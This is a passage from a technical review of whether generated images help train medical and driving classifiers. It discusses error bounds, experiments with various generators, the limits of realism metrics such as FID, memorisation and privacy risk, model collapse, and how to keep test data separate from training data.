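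The paper also cites a medical exception. Another team adapted Stable Diffusion to real medical images, and a classifier trained on its output beat one trained on medical images retrieved from LAION. But the adapted generator had an advantage because it had learned from medical images that the search did not cover. Retrieval is impossible when the original data is private, as hospital scans usually are.

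### A bound on the harm

Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, analyse what happens when a generator has learned only from the classifier's own training set. Let *P* be the distribution of real labelled images and *G* that of generated ones. If a developer adds α generated images for every real one, the classifier trains on the mixture

$$P_\alpha=\frac{1}{1+\alpha}P+\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}G$$

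The total variation distance *d* measures the gap between *P*, the distribution of real labelled images, and *G*, the distribution of generated ones. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *G* give to any set of labelled images. If 10% of real X-rays show a faint nodule and only 2% of generated ones do, *d* is at least 0.08. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

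For any fixed classifier, the expected error on the mixture differs from the expected error on real images by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d$$

If the distance is 0.2, adding one generated image per real one shifts the expected error by at most 0.1, and adding four shifts it by at most 0.16. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of the one-to-one mixture could therefore be wrong on up to 20% of real images. The shift can't exceed 0.2, however many generated images the developer adds.

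This shift can distort training in two ways. The selected classifier may do better on the mixture than on real images, and the best classifier for real images may do worse on the mixture. The penalty in Kua and Song's bound is therefore twice the shift, or 0.2 and 0.32 in this example.

The bound applies to the excess risk, which is how far the trained classifier's expected error lies above the lowest error that any classifier of its type could reach. For *n* real images, and counting each mistake as 1, it holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

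$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{excess risk}\;\lesssim\;&\frac{2\alpha}{1+\alpha}\,d+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{(1+\alpha)\,n}}\\
&+\beta\left[\frac{\sqrt{\alpha n}}{1+\alpha}\sqrt{\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}}+\frac{\log n+\alpha\log(\alpha n)}{1+\alpha}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}\right]\\
&+\frac{T\log n}{1+\alpha}\log\tfrac{1}{\delta}+\hat R
\end{aligned}
$$

The symbol ≲ means that the formula leaves out constant factors. The terms are:

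- **Distribution gap.** The term with *d* is the possible cost of learning from *G* instead of *P*. It grows as the developer adds generated images.
- **Sample size.** The square root after it shrinks as the training set grows. This is the statistical benefit of having more images.
- **Stability.** β is the most that replacing one training image can change the classifier's loss on any image.
- **Dependence.** *T* measures how much replacing one real image can change the set of generated images. It would be large for a generator that memorises, and it is zero for a generator that learned from unrelated data.
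- **Training error.** *R̂* is the classifier's error on the mixture it trained on.

The first two terms show when the gap is likely to matter. With 1,000 real images, and leaving out the constants, the sample-size term is about 0.0316. Adding one generated image per real one lowers it to 0.0224, a benefit of about 0.009. The gap term rises by *d*, so the gap outweighs the benefit when *d* is above 0.009. With 100 real images, that limit is about 0.03. The more real data a developer has, the smaller the gap must be for generated images to help, which fits the finding that generated medical images tend to help most when real ones are scarce.

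But a generator trained on fewer images is also less accurate. When Kua and Song kept only a fifth of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, their lower estimate of *d* for one diffusion model rose from 0.08 to 0.31. Extra images would therefore help a small hospital more than a large one, but a generator the small hospital trained itself would be less likely to produce good ones.

The bound also implies a limit on how much generated images can help. If a classifier trained on real images is wrong 5% of the time, and the best classifier of its type would be wrong 4% of the time, even perfect generated images can't reduce its error rate by more than one percentage point.

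### What happened in the experiments

Kua and Song tested these ideas on six sets of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, two sets of simple greyscale images, BloodMNIST, and DermaMNIST, which shows skin lesions. They used four classifiers and four generators, and added 0.2 to 8 generated images per real one. One generator was a variational autoencoder (VAE), an older kind that makes blurrier images. The others were a standard diffusion model (DDPM), a related score-based model (VP-SDE), and a flow-matching model.

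They also tried ordinary augmentation, adding the same number of cropped, flipped or distorted copies of real images and training for the same number of steps. With eight extra images per real one, training took about nine times as many steps as it did on real images alone.

The study's largest gain was on CIFAR-100, where generated images raised the accuracy of a ConvNeXt-V2 classifier from 41.9% to 66.4%. Ordinary augmentation achieved most of the largest gains without a generator, so much of the apparent benefit did not depend on the images being generated, as in Dream4Drive's equal-budget comparison.

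ResNet-18, the most accurate classifier on CIFAR-100, had less to gain. It scored 76.7% when trained on real images alone. Only one of the 24 combinations of mixing ratio and generator that did not use the VAE did better, at 77.1%.

The results for skin lesions were the most varied. The table gives test accuracy in per cent with eight extra images per real one.

| Classifier | Real only | VAE | DDPM | VP-SDE | Flow matching | Ordinary augmentation |
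|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 77.2 | 82.8 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| ViT | 77.6 | 78.0 | 72.6 | 75.7 | 75.1 | 78.4 |
| Swin-T | 77.3 | 77.3 | 73.7 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 79.8 |
| ConvNeXt-V2 | 74.1 | 73.1 | 69.3 | 72.8 | 72.3 | 74.9 |

The same VP-SDE images raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 4.5 points and lowered the other three classifiers' accuracy by 1.3 to 2.0 points. A developer can't assume that a generated dataset that helped one network will help another. Only ordinary augmentation improved all four, although its smallest gains are within the margin of error for a test set of 2,005 images.

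Nobody can compute *d* directly for images, so Kua and Song estimated a lower limit. If a classifier is wrong on 10% of real images and 33% of generated ones, *d* must be at least 0.23. Generators with a larger estimated gap tended to help less on five of the six datasets. But some of the same test errors went into both the estimated gap and the measured gain, which may explain part of this relationship.

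### What the bound can't predict

A developer can't use the bound to determine whether a particular set of generated images will help. The bound limits how bad the result could be, and a mixture with a higher limit can still produce a better classifier. The stability terms add another problem, because the only value of β certain to be safe is 1. With 1,000 real images, that value puts the bound far above 1, the highest possible error rate. Kua and Song use the bound to interpret their results, not to predict the size or direction of a change.

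Total variation distance also counts every difference between real and generated images, whether or not it affects the task. Wang and colleagues trained a network that distinguished real CIFAR-10 images from generated ones with more than 98% accuracy. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*)/2, so *d* must be about 0.96 or more. A gap that large makes the bound useless, yet the generated images improved classifiers. The researchers also found that real and generated images overlapped considerably in the features that an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier uses.

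A small distance can also be misleading. If a generator leaves out a form of a disease that affects 1% of patients, this omission alone makes *d* only 0.01. The expected error barely changes even if the downstream model misses all of those patients.

The bound also applies only if the test images come from the same distribution as the real training images, so it can't explain why generated X-rays helped Boston's diagnostic models more at several outside hospitals than in Boston.

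### Which differences matter

Generated images can differ from real ones in appearance, for example by containing generator traces that can become shortcuts. They can also lack variety, which is hard to notice because each image may look correct. Wang and colleagues measured how much the images within each class varied in a pretrained network's features. Real photographs scored 2.09 and generated ones 1.17. The researchers suggest that this lack of variety is one reason each additional generated image adds less.

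A generator can also combine features wrongly. An Airbus A320 has one engine under each wing, but *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* shows generated A320s with the wrong engines or wheels. Such images may teach a network what aircraft look like in general without teaching it to recognise an A320. The enlarged hearts that appear unrequested in generated X-rays are a similar error.

Finally, generated images can change how common each class is. Developers often generate equal numbers of healthy and diseased images, although most patients don't have the disease. A model trained on balanced classes learns scores that are correct for a population in which half the patients are ill. If *s* is its score and π the disease's real prevalence, Bayes' theorem gives the actual probability *p*:

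$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Suppose a classifier is calibrated on balanced data, but the disease has a prevalence of 1%. A score of 0.5 then means a probability of 1%, a score of 0.9 means about 8%, and only a score of 0.99 means 50%. A doctor who read 0.5 as an even chance would greatly overestimate the risk, and a threshold chosen on the balanced data could cause many false alarms. The same problem can affect a detector trained on scenes with far more cyclists than real roads have.

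Unlike missing variety, a mismatch in class prevalence is easy to correct if the developer knows the real prevalence and the generated images are representative within each class. The correction doesn't change the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same and can't be used to detect the mismatch.

Adding generated images can greatly change how often each class appears in the training set. In DermaMNIST, one class makes up 67% of both the real training images and the test images. Kua and Song added equal numbers of generated images for all seven classes, which reduced that class to about 20% of the training set at eight generated images per real one. But they balanced their ordinary augmentation in the same way and it still improved accuracy, so the change in class frequency can't by itself explain why some generators made the classifiers worse.

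### Do generated images extend the data?

Developers with few real images hope that a generator will supply cases their training set lacks. The 2026 trauma study, *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tested this for robots that assess casualties after a disaster. Its dataset has 362 photographs of 211 actors and medical manikins with simulated injuries. Four hours of setup and photography usually produced only 8 to 16 usable images, while each generator the researchers ran themselves could make 2,000 images per class in under 48 hours on one processor.

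The researchers trained classifiers to detect severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs, and kept all of each subject's photographs in either the training or the validation set. They used each method to expand the training set to 2,000 images per class. The baseline was AugMix, which blends altered versions of a real image and doesn't use a generator.

The table shows recall for ResNet classifiers, averaged over the classes, in percentage points above or below AugMix. Img2Img adds noise to a real image and denoises it, IP-Adapter generates images from a reference picture, and DreamBooth adapts a diffusion model to a few examples.

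| Method | Severe bleeding | Head | Torso | Arms | Legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI image generator | −15.2 | −7.9 | −23.1 | −26.9 | +4.7 |
| Stable Diffusion | −4.6 | +0.1 | −4.6 | −5.1 | −9.5 |
| StyleGAN2 (a GAN) | −7.0 | +2.5 | +8.6 | −20.5 | +5.3 |
| DreamBooth | −8.2 | +0.1 | −2.8 | −2.6 | +2.3 |
| Img2Img | −9.0 | +8.0 | +7.8 | −9.7 | +21.8 |
| Img2Img with DreamBooth | +1.2 | +9.3 | +8.9 | −0.9 | +2.7 |
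| IP-Adapter | +2.1 | +32.6 | +6.8 | −3.6 | −4.2 |

No method beat AugMix on all five tasks, and the researchers conclude that generated images don't reliably add the variation a classifier needs. The results in the table are slightly more encouraging, since Img2Img with DreamBooth beat AugMix on four tasks and scored less than a point below it on the fifth, and the three methods that start from a real image had the best averages. But each validation set held only about 60 subjects, so a few photographs could change a score considerably.

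The researchers tested whether generated images were harder or easier than real ones. They picked about 50 good images generated by each of several methods and gave them to classifiers trained on real images with AugMix. Recall was between 11% and 45% higher than on comparable real photographs. The generated wounds were often clean, well lit and seen from a good angle. A classifier learns little from cases it already gets right. Choosing the images by hand may have exaggerated the difference in recall, because people tend to choose clear examples.

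The trauma dataset is unusually small, so the researchers repeated the experiment with photographs of industrial welds. Training on 2,000 real images per class gave a recall of 77.5%. Expanding 500 real images per class to 2,000 gave 80.5% with AugMix and 75.4% to 77.8% with the generative methods. The generated images roughly made up for the 1,500 missing real ones, but AugMix did better and needed no generator.

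*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent benefit for chest X-rays either. Adding 4,000 generated images to 1,000 real ones improved detection of some findings and worsened detection of others. Moroianu and colleagues' gains came from far more generated images and mostly from pretraining on them, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

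### Training generators on generated images

Generated images may end up in the data used to train the next generator, for example if a hospital adds them to its archive without marking them. Errors can then build up from one round to the next. Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, calculated how fresh real data limits this. If a fraction *r* of each round's training data is real, an error made *m* rounds ago keeps a weight of about

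$$(1-r)^{2m}$$

When half the data is real, an error from three rounds ago keeps less than 2% of its weight, compared with 53% when a tenth is real. If every round adds the same small error, the total levels off at about 1.3 times one round's error with half the data real and 5.3 times with a tenth real, ignoring constant factors. Real data therefore reduces the weight of old errors but doesn't prevent new ones. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that the decline can persist even when developers mix real and generated data.

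Rare findings are especially vulnerable when generators are trained on other generators' images. If one generator makes a rare finding slightly less common than it should be, the next has fewer examples to learn from. He et al. trained a series of chest X-ray generators, each only on the previous one's output. By the fourth generation, consolidation and pneumonia had become much less common in the images, while more frequent findings such as an enlarged heart had stayed fairly stable. The share of male patients rose from 53% to 70%. The researchers counted the findings with a classifier, and image quality fell sharply, so some of the missing disease may have been present but unrecognisable.

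Generating up to five times as many images did not stop the decline. Keeping 75% real data in each round helped, but with 25% real data the age distribution was as distorted as with none.

Counting rare cases can also hide the loss of typical examples. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained generators on small pictures of clothing and accessories in which bags were the rare class. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the images as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. They had deliberately altered some generated images between rounds, which made the classifier label other items as bags and made real-looking bags less typical. A hospital that checked only how many generated X-rays a classifier labelled "pneumothorax"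 could miss the same kind of change.

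## Do realism scores identify the images that help?

Realism scores can show that a generator is poor, but they are unreliable for choosing among sets of images that all look fairly realistic. In a 2026 experiment on skin lesions, FID, the most common score, was the best single guide on average but gave no measurable benefit for the rarest diagnosis. A generator can also get an excellent score by copying its training images, but the copies teach a downstream model nothing new and expose patients' data.

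### How FID works

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network called Inception-v3 first converts every image into 2,048 numbers, called features. The network learned these features by sorting everyday photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle.

The evaluator then fits a Gaussian, the multidimensional version of a bell curve, to the features of each set. Each Gaussian has a mean μ, which holds the average of every feature, and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. FID is the squared distance between the two Gaussians:

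$$\text{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here *r* stands for real and *g* for generated, and Tr adds up the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first term compares the averages and the second compares the spread. With a single feature, the formula reduces to

$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

where σ is the standard deviation. If both sets have a mean of 5, but the real images have a standard deviation of 2 and the generated ones 1, FID is 1. The generated images are right on average but vary too little.

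FID has no natural threshold for realism, because even two sets of real images differ by chance. In *Multimodal Taxonomic Conditioning for Generative Plankton Imagery* (2026), two separate samples of 3,000 real plankton images had an FID of 10.98. That figure would change with the number of images, so FIDs are comparable only when researchers compute them in the same way.

### Why a good FID can hide a missing lesion

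Suppose a feature has a mean of 0 in common skin lesions and 3 in a rare one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and the rare lesion makes up 1% of the real images. A generator that omits the rare lesion but is otherwise accurate has an FID of about 0.003 on this feature. Another generator includes every lesion but makes all its images slightly too bright, which shifts the feature by 0.1. Its FID is 0.01, more than three times as high, although its images would probably be much more useful.

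FID also can't show that a lesion has the wrong label, because researchers usually compute it over all classes together. If a generator produced moles when prompted for melanoma, and equally many melanomas when prompted for moles, its FID would be the same as if every image matched its prompt. But a classifier trained on those images would learn to swap the two diagnoses.

Computing FID separately for each diagnosis would expose this error, but estimating the covariance matrix properly takes roughly 2,048 real images and as many generated ones. ISIC-2018, a public collection of skin lesion photographs, has that many training images only for ordinary moles. The other six diagnoses, which most need extra images, have between 92 and 890 each, too few to compute FID reliably.

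In 2019, Suman Ravuri and Oriol Vinyals proposed scoring a generator by its usefulness instead. They trained a classifier only on the generator's images and used its accuracy on real ones as the generator's score. According to *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, this exposed large deficits that FID and similar scores had not.

### A tournament of 16 metrics

In that 2026 paper, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh applied the same idea to the metrics. They used each of 16 metrics to choose a set of training images from one large pool, then compared the classifiers trained on each set.

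They first trained a diffusion model on 8,012 real photographs from ISIC-2018. They saved it at four points in training and generated images at four guidance scales, which gave 16 configurations of varying quality. Each configuration produced 17,217 images, for a total of 275,472.

Twelve of the metrics score single images. One of them measures an image's distance from the third most similar real photograph, so it is close to a literal measure of realism. For each of these metrics, the researchers kept the best-scoring images of each diagnosis. The other four metrics, including FID, score whole sets. For these, the researchers drew 30 random selections from the best-scoring configuration. Every selection had 8,012 images and the same mix of diagnoses as the real data. As a control, the researchers drew 60 random selections from the whole pool.

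They then trained the final layer of Swin-B, an existing image classifier, on each selection and tested it on 2,003 real photographs. Their measure was F2, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives more weight to recall, because missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm:

$$F_2=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}$$

A classifier with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.8 has an F2 of 0.71, but swapping the two values lowers it to 0.54. Macro-F2 averages F2 over the seven diagnoses, so a rare lesion counts as much as an ordinary mole.

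FID was the best single metric on average. The classifiers trained on its selections had a macro-F2 of 0.511, compared with 0.475 for random selections and 0.542 for the real photographs. Eleven of the twelve metrics that score single images did worse than random selection. The results varied considerably between diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Random | FID | Best result | Metric with the best result |
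|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.326 | 0.373 | 0.445 | Distance to real images |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0.528 | 0.583 | 0.597 | Distance to real images |
| Benign keratosis | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.561 | Distance to real images |
| Actinic keratosis or early carcinoma | 0.343 | 0.375 | 0.596 | Structural match to nearest real image |
| Dermatofibroma | 0.156 | 0.137 | 0.225 | Similarity to the average for the diagnosis |
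| Vascular lesion | 0.548 | 0.680 | 0.680 | FID |
| Ordinary mole | 0.930 | 0.927 | 0.936 | FID with features from another network |

No metric was best for every diagnosis. FID worked very well for vascular lesions but gave no measurable advantage for dermatofibroma, a benign growth with only 92 real training images. Choosing the images closest to real photographs gave the best results for three diagnoses, including melanoma. But it lowered F2 for dermatofibroma to 0.053, and its macro-F2 was 0.454, lower than with random selection. Perhaps the closest images were mostly typical cases that resembled one another. Choosing the images least like the rest of the pool did even worse, with a macro-F2 of 0.248.

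The best result for each diagnosis probably exaggerates what a metric can do, because it is the highest of 16 scores on the same photographs. There was also only one training run for each metric that scores single images. The test set included only 23 dermatofibromas, so one photograph could change recall for that diagnosis by four percentage points. Kumarasinghe and colleagues did not test a configuration picked at random, so FID's advantage might come from using a single configuration instead of a mixture of all 16.

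The researchers then combined 15 of the metrics, giving each metric more weight for the diagnoses where it had worked well. They also removed generated images that were too similar to a real training photograph, and tried four limits on this similarity. This time they added 8,012 selected images to the real ones and tested the classifiers on 1,512 new photographs. They also repeated most of the procedure with a second classifier, ResNet-50, but tried only one similarity limit and kept the design they had developed for Swin-B. The table shows macro-F2:

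| Images added to the real ones | Swin-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | 0.558 |
| Random selection | 0.556 | 0.547 |
| Selected by FID | 0.570 | 0.558 |
| Selected by the combined method | 0.584–0.587 | 0.552 |

The combined method improved Swin-B's macro-F2 by 0.0136 to 0.0164 over FID, about as much as FID had improved it over random selection. The gain was statistically significant at all four similarity limits. For melanoma, however, the most dangerous of the seven diagnoses, the combined method scored 0.007 to 0.027 lower than FID, although only the largest loss was clearly more than chance.

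For ResNet-50, the combined method was no better than FID or random selection, and adding generated images brought no clear benefit. The average ranking of the metrics was similar for both classifiers, but the best metric for a given diagnosis usually differed between them. A developer who wanted to choose metrics by diagnosis would therefore have to repeat the tournament for each new classifier, which took 193 training runs for Swin-B.

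### Filtering for typical brain scans

A set of images can have a reasonable FID and still represent very little of the variety in real images. In *Do Synthetic Brain MRIs Reliably Improve Tumour Classification?*, José Rafael Noriega Cedeño trained 12 GANs, one for each combination of four diagnoses and three viewing directions. Each GAN learned from only 310 to 521 real images. Their FIDs ranged from 25 to 54, which the study rates as good or better. But their coverage, the share of real images with a close match among the generated ones, was 1% to 9%.

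Choosing GAN versions by FID may have contributed to the low coverage. Noriega Cedeño saved many versions of each GAN and kept only those in the best FID band before considering coverage. Noriega Cedeño acknowledges that this could have excluded versions with more variety.

He also tested whether removing unusual images would make the rest more useful. His filter compared the features of each generated scan with those of real scans, and rejected any that were more unusual than 97.5% of the real ones. This removed 992 of the 12,239 generated scans, and he picked a varied subset of the rest. The table shows the accuracy of three classifiers, averaged over ten training runs, with one or two generated scans for every real one.

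| Classifier | Real only | One, unfiltered | One, filtered | Two, unfiltered | Two, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 80.69% | 80.30% | 79.59% | 80.32% | 80.29% |
| Small convolutional network | 93.92% | 94.92% | 94.70% | 94.99% | 94.67% |
| MobileViTV2 | 94.18% | 94.91% | 94.98% | 94.96% | 94.70% |

The filtered scans gave lower accuracy than the unfiltered ones in five of the six comparisons, though most of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. In the sixth, filtering raised MobileViTV2's accuracy by 0.07 points. MobileViTV2 with filtered scans also showed the study's largest statistically significant gain over real scans alone, so filtering did not ruin the images, but it didn't reliably make them more useful either. Because the filtered sets were made by both removing unusual scans and picking varied ones, the experiment can't separate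 the effects of the two steps.

Coverage was not a good guide to utility either. The GANs for glioma, a type of brain tumour, had the highest average coverage, but recognition scores improved most for scans with no tumour, where coverage was only moderate.

### Do doctors' judgements predict utility?

A doctor can notice a medical error that barely affects FID, but there is little evidence on whether doctors' realism ratings predict how useful images are for training. The studies that come closest are on skin disease, and Kumarasinghe and colleagues summarise several of them.

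Luschi and colleagues (2025) found that 17 dermatologists could tell real melanoma images from generated ones with only 64% accuracy. For 25 of the generated images, the researchers found no significant relationship between a standard similarity score and how accurately the dermatologists diagnosed them. This suggests that the score can't replace a doctor's assessment. The result doesn't show whether the images that doctors found convincing would train a better classifier.

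Nagi and colleagues (2026) had paediatric dermatologists approve or reject each generated image. Training with the approved images worked better than using all the generated images or none of them. The gain was largest for patients with dark skin, but that group had only seven patients. *Doctor Approved* (2025) found that generated images of skin diseases were often medically inaccurate and made a diagnostic model worse. The researchers used experts' feedback to correct the generator, and accuracy then rose by 9 to 14 percentage points.

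These results support asking doctors whether an image shows the right disease, which is a different question from whether it looks real. A realistic picture of a benign mole is a harmful training image if its label is melanoma. In the X-ray study by Schuit and colleagues, radiologists mostly could not tell generated images from real ones, yet they often disagreed with the labels.

### Memorisation

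A generator that copies its training images produces perfectly realistic images that add no new information for the downstream model. If it reproduces the whole training set evenly, its FID against that set is 0, but the downstream model learns only what it could have learned from another pass through the originals. In medical imaging, sharing the copies would also expose patients' scans.

Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite two studies that measured memorisation in medical generators. Dar and colleagues (2025) found that diffusion models of CT, MRI and X-ray images had memorised about 37% of patient scans, and warned that a copy could be traced back to the patient. Akbar and colleagues (2023) found that diffusion models were more likely than GANs to memorise brain scans and chest X-rays, particularly when the training set was small. The risk is therefore greatest for developers with few real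 images, who also have the most reason to use generated ones.

No study had measured an equivalent rate for skin lesions, so the tournament included a safety score. For each generated image, the researchers found the most similar training photograph, using features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network. An exact copy has a similarity of 1. The safety score is 1 minus the average similarity, so a higher score means the images are less similar to the training photographs.

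Random selections scored 0.164, FID selections scored 0.116, and the combined method's selections scored between 0.115 and 0.144, depending on the similarity limit. Every curated set was less safe than random selection by this measure. Of the 16 configurations, the one with the best FID was also the closest to the training photographs.

A low safety score does not prove copying. Real photographs not used to train the generator scored 0.115, so the images selected by FID were no closer to the training set than photographs of new patients were. The random selections also included many images from early in the generator's training, which were far from the training photographs partly because they were of poor quality. Pure noise would probably get a very high safety score for the same reason.

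The average can also hide a few copies. When the researchers replaced 80 of 8,012 generated images with exact copies of training photographs, the score fell by only 0.0013. Checking the closest matches is therefore important too. In the whole pool, seven images had a similarity of at least 0.97 to a training photograph, while none of the new real photographs did.

In this experiment, the strictest similarity limit, 0.90, removed 36,929 closely matching images, or 13% of the pool, with no measurable loss in macro-F2. But no limit cleanly separated copies from lookalikes. The researchers checked this with pairs of real photographs, including some pairs that showed the same lesion. Fewer than 1% of the pairs above 0.90 showed the same lesion. Above 0.97, 96% did, but this limit caught only a tenth as many same-lesion pairs as the lower one.

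### Running a real-trained detector on generated scenes

Driving researchers often measure realism with a perception system instead of a general image network. They take a detector trained on real scenes, run it on generated ones, and compare its output with the layout given to the generator. If the layout specifies a van and the image shows a recognisable van in the right place, the detector should find it.

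Zhu and colleagues ran this test with BEVFormer, which detects objects and also maps the road from above. They scored the maps by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas divided by the total area they cover, averaged over categories such as road and crossing. Both scores below are percentages.

| Generator | mIoU for maps | mAP for objects |
|---|---|---|
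| MagicDrive | 18.34 | 11.86 |
| MagicDrive3D | 18.27 | 12.05 |
| MagicDrive-V2 | 20.40 | 18.17 |
| DiVE | 35.96 | 24.55 |
| WorldSplat | 38.49 | 29.34 |

The test can reveal differences that FID does not. MagicDrive3D and MagicDrive-V2 have almost the same FID (20.7 and 20.9), but the detector found objects much more accurately in scenes from MagicDrive-V2. FID depends on what the images look like overall, while the detector's score also depends on whether objects are where the layout specifies.

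Zhu and colleagues give no score for BEVFormer on the corresponding real scenes, so it isn't clear how much the score of 38.49 could improve. A low score is also ambiguous, because the generator may have left out a cyclist or the detector may have missed one that was there.

Scenes can score highly without being useful for training. The detector does best on objects that it already recognises easily, and it learns least from these. A generator that drew every cyclist in daylight, side-on and unobstructed would outscore one that drew realistic but difficult cyclists at dusk, even though the dusk scenes might be much better training data. WorldSplat has the highest score in this test, but it is uncertain whether its scenes help, because the reported gain may come from longer training.

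Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction*, compared a detector's results on generated and real images of the same view. Their system, from the self-driving company Waabi, builds a 3D model of a recorded street and uses a diffusion model to repair views that the cameras did not film. For the test, they built each scene from the front camera alone and rendered the view of the front-left camera, whose real recording they had kept aside. Average precision, which here measured how well the detector's results on the rendered images agreed with its results on the real ones, was 0.560 for an ordinary 3D reconstruction and 0.785 for their system.

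They also used both methods to make training images from a viewpoint three metres to the side. A detector trained on real images had an mAP of 25.6. Adding the ordinary reconstructions raised it to 25.8, and adding images from the new system raised it to 27.7. So the method with better agreement also gave better training images. This is encouraging, but only two methods were compared, and one of them left obvious holes and distortions.

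### Comparing how a driving model responds

In *Drive&Gen*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured realism with a planner, a model that takes in video and outputs the path the car should follow. The researchers, most of them at Waymo, reasoned that the right path depends mainly on the road and the other road users, not on the colour of the cars. If a generated video shows the same traffic as a real one, the planner should respond the same way to both.

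The planner can produce different paths for the same video, so the researchers sampled ten from the real video and ten from the generated one. They measured the distance between the two groups by matching each path to the nearest one in the other group:

$$T=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\min_j\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert+\frac{1}{20}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\min_i\lVert a_i-b_j\rVert$$

*a* stands for the paths from the real video and *b* for those from the generated one. The researchers then shuffled all 20 paths into two new groups of ten and computed the distance again, 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles gave a larger distance than the original grouping, the researchers concluded that the planner had responded differently to the two videos. Even with perfect generated videos, chance would produce this result in about 5% of scenes, so the highest expected score is 95%.

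They compared the results with the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), which adapts FID to video. The table covers 5,000 scenes.

| Generated video | Scenes with no detected difference | FVD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as the real video | 69.6% | 39.9 |
| No boxes for road users | 55.3% | 39.0 |
| Changed to rain | 69.3% | 151.3 |
| Changed to night | 67.7% | 493.4 |

When the researchers stopped telling the generator where the other road users were, the planner's responses matched less often, but FVD improved slightly. The videos still looked like ordinary traffic, although it no longer matched the traffic in the real scene. For night scenes, FVD worsened more than 12-fold because night is rare in the real videos used for comparison, but the planner's responses hardly changed.

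The planner test can miss errors too. Its score was still 55.3% without any boxes, so the test missed the incorrect traffic in more than half of the scenes. If a generator removed a pedestrian standing on the pavement, the planner might choose the same path, but a detector trained on that scene would get a wrong label. With only ten paths from each video, the test may also miss small differences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't directly assess physical realism or the implications for road safety.

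The same generator did help to train the planner. After 20,000 training steps on generated videos and 20,000 on real ones, the planner's average error over five seconds was about 2% lower than after 40,000 steps on real videos alone. At night it was about 3% lower. The total number of steps was the same, so extra training can't explain the difference. But the researchers used only one generator's videos to train planners, so the experiment doesn't show that a generator with a higher score on their test would produce better training data.

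### Realism scores as a first screen

One reason to keep realism scores is that they take little compute and can rule out poor generators. In the skin lesion pool, FID was between 111 and 120 for images from the earliest point in training, and 29.7 for the best configuration. A developer could discard the early versions without training a classifier. This would save more time for a driving detector, which takes much longer to train than the final layer of Swin-B.

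Large differences in FID do seem to indicate something about how useful images are for training. *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (2026) trained classifiers to recognise 19 conditions, using 100,000 images from each of two generators. The generator with an FID of 40.8 gave a macro-F1 of 0.47, and the one with an FID of 72.7 gave 0.43. (F1 is like F2 but weights precision and recall equally.) FID ranked the two correctly, but real images gave 0.72, so a large improvement in FID closed only a small part of the gap. FID also agreed with the training results in Che and colleagues' experiment, where it was 170 for the ordinary reconstructions and 88 for the better system.

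Small differences in realism scores are a much weaker basis for a decision. The tournament's set-level metrics led to three different configurations. The one with an FID of 29.7 gave a macro-F2 of 0.511, while the other two, with FIDs of 33.4 and 35.1, both gave 0.485. Even the configuration with the best FID was no better than random selection for dermatofibroma.

A developer can therefore use FID to narrow a long list of generators to a few, then train the downstream model on images from each and compare the results for every diagnosis or type of road user. The developer has to check separately whether a generator has copied its training images, because copying improves FID.

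## How should a model trained on generated images be validated?

A developer should test the model on real patients or real drives that neither the generator nor the model has learned from, and compare it with a model trained for just as long on real images alone. Generated test images can reveal failures, but a good score on them doesn't show that the model will work in a hospital or on a road.

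### Separate the data before training the generator

Suppose a hospital has 12,000 chest X-rays from 8,000 patients and wants a model that detects pneumothorax. Before training a generator, the developer should divide the patients into three groups, for training, tuning and the final test, and keep each patient's X-rays in the same group. Otherwise the generator can pass information about test patients to the detection model and inflate its score, an error called data leakage.

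Test data need to be set aside before the generator is trained. Eckardt and colleagues seem to have made the mistake of dividing their data afterward in their bone marrow study. Written reports need to be separated in the same way as images, because a prompt based on a test patient's report also contains information about that patient.

For driving data, the developer should put all frames from a drive in the same set, either training or test. Camera frames half a second apart are nearly identical, so a random split of frames would put near-copies in both sets. If the recording cars pass the same junction every day, the developer should also split the data by place. Inserting objects cut from test recordings into training scenes would also leak test data into training.

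A developer who downloads a generator has to find out which images its makers trained it on, because they may include images from the public dataset that the developer plans to use as a test.

### Keep the test set real and locked away

The test images should all be real, and developers should not use them to make any choices, such as which guidance scale to use, how to filter out bad images, or what share of the training set to generate. Those choices should depend only on results from the tuning group.

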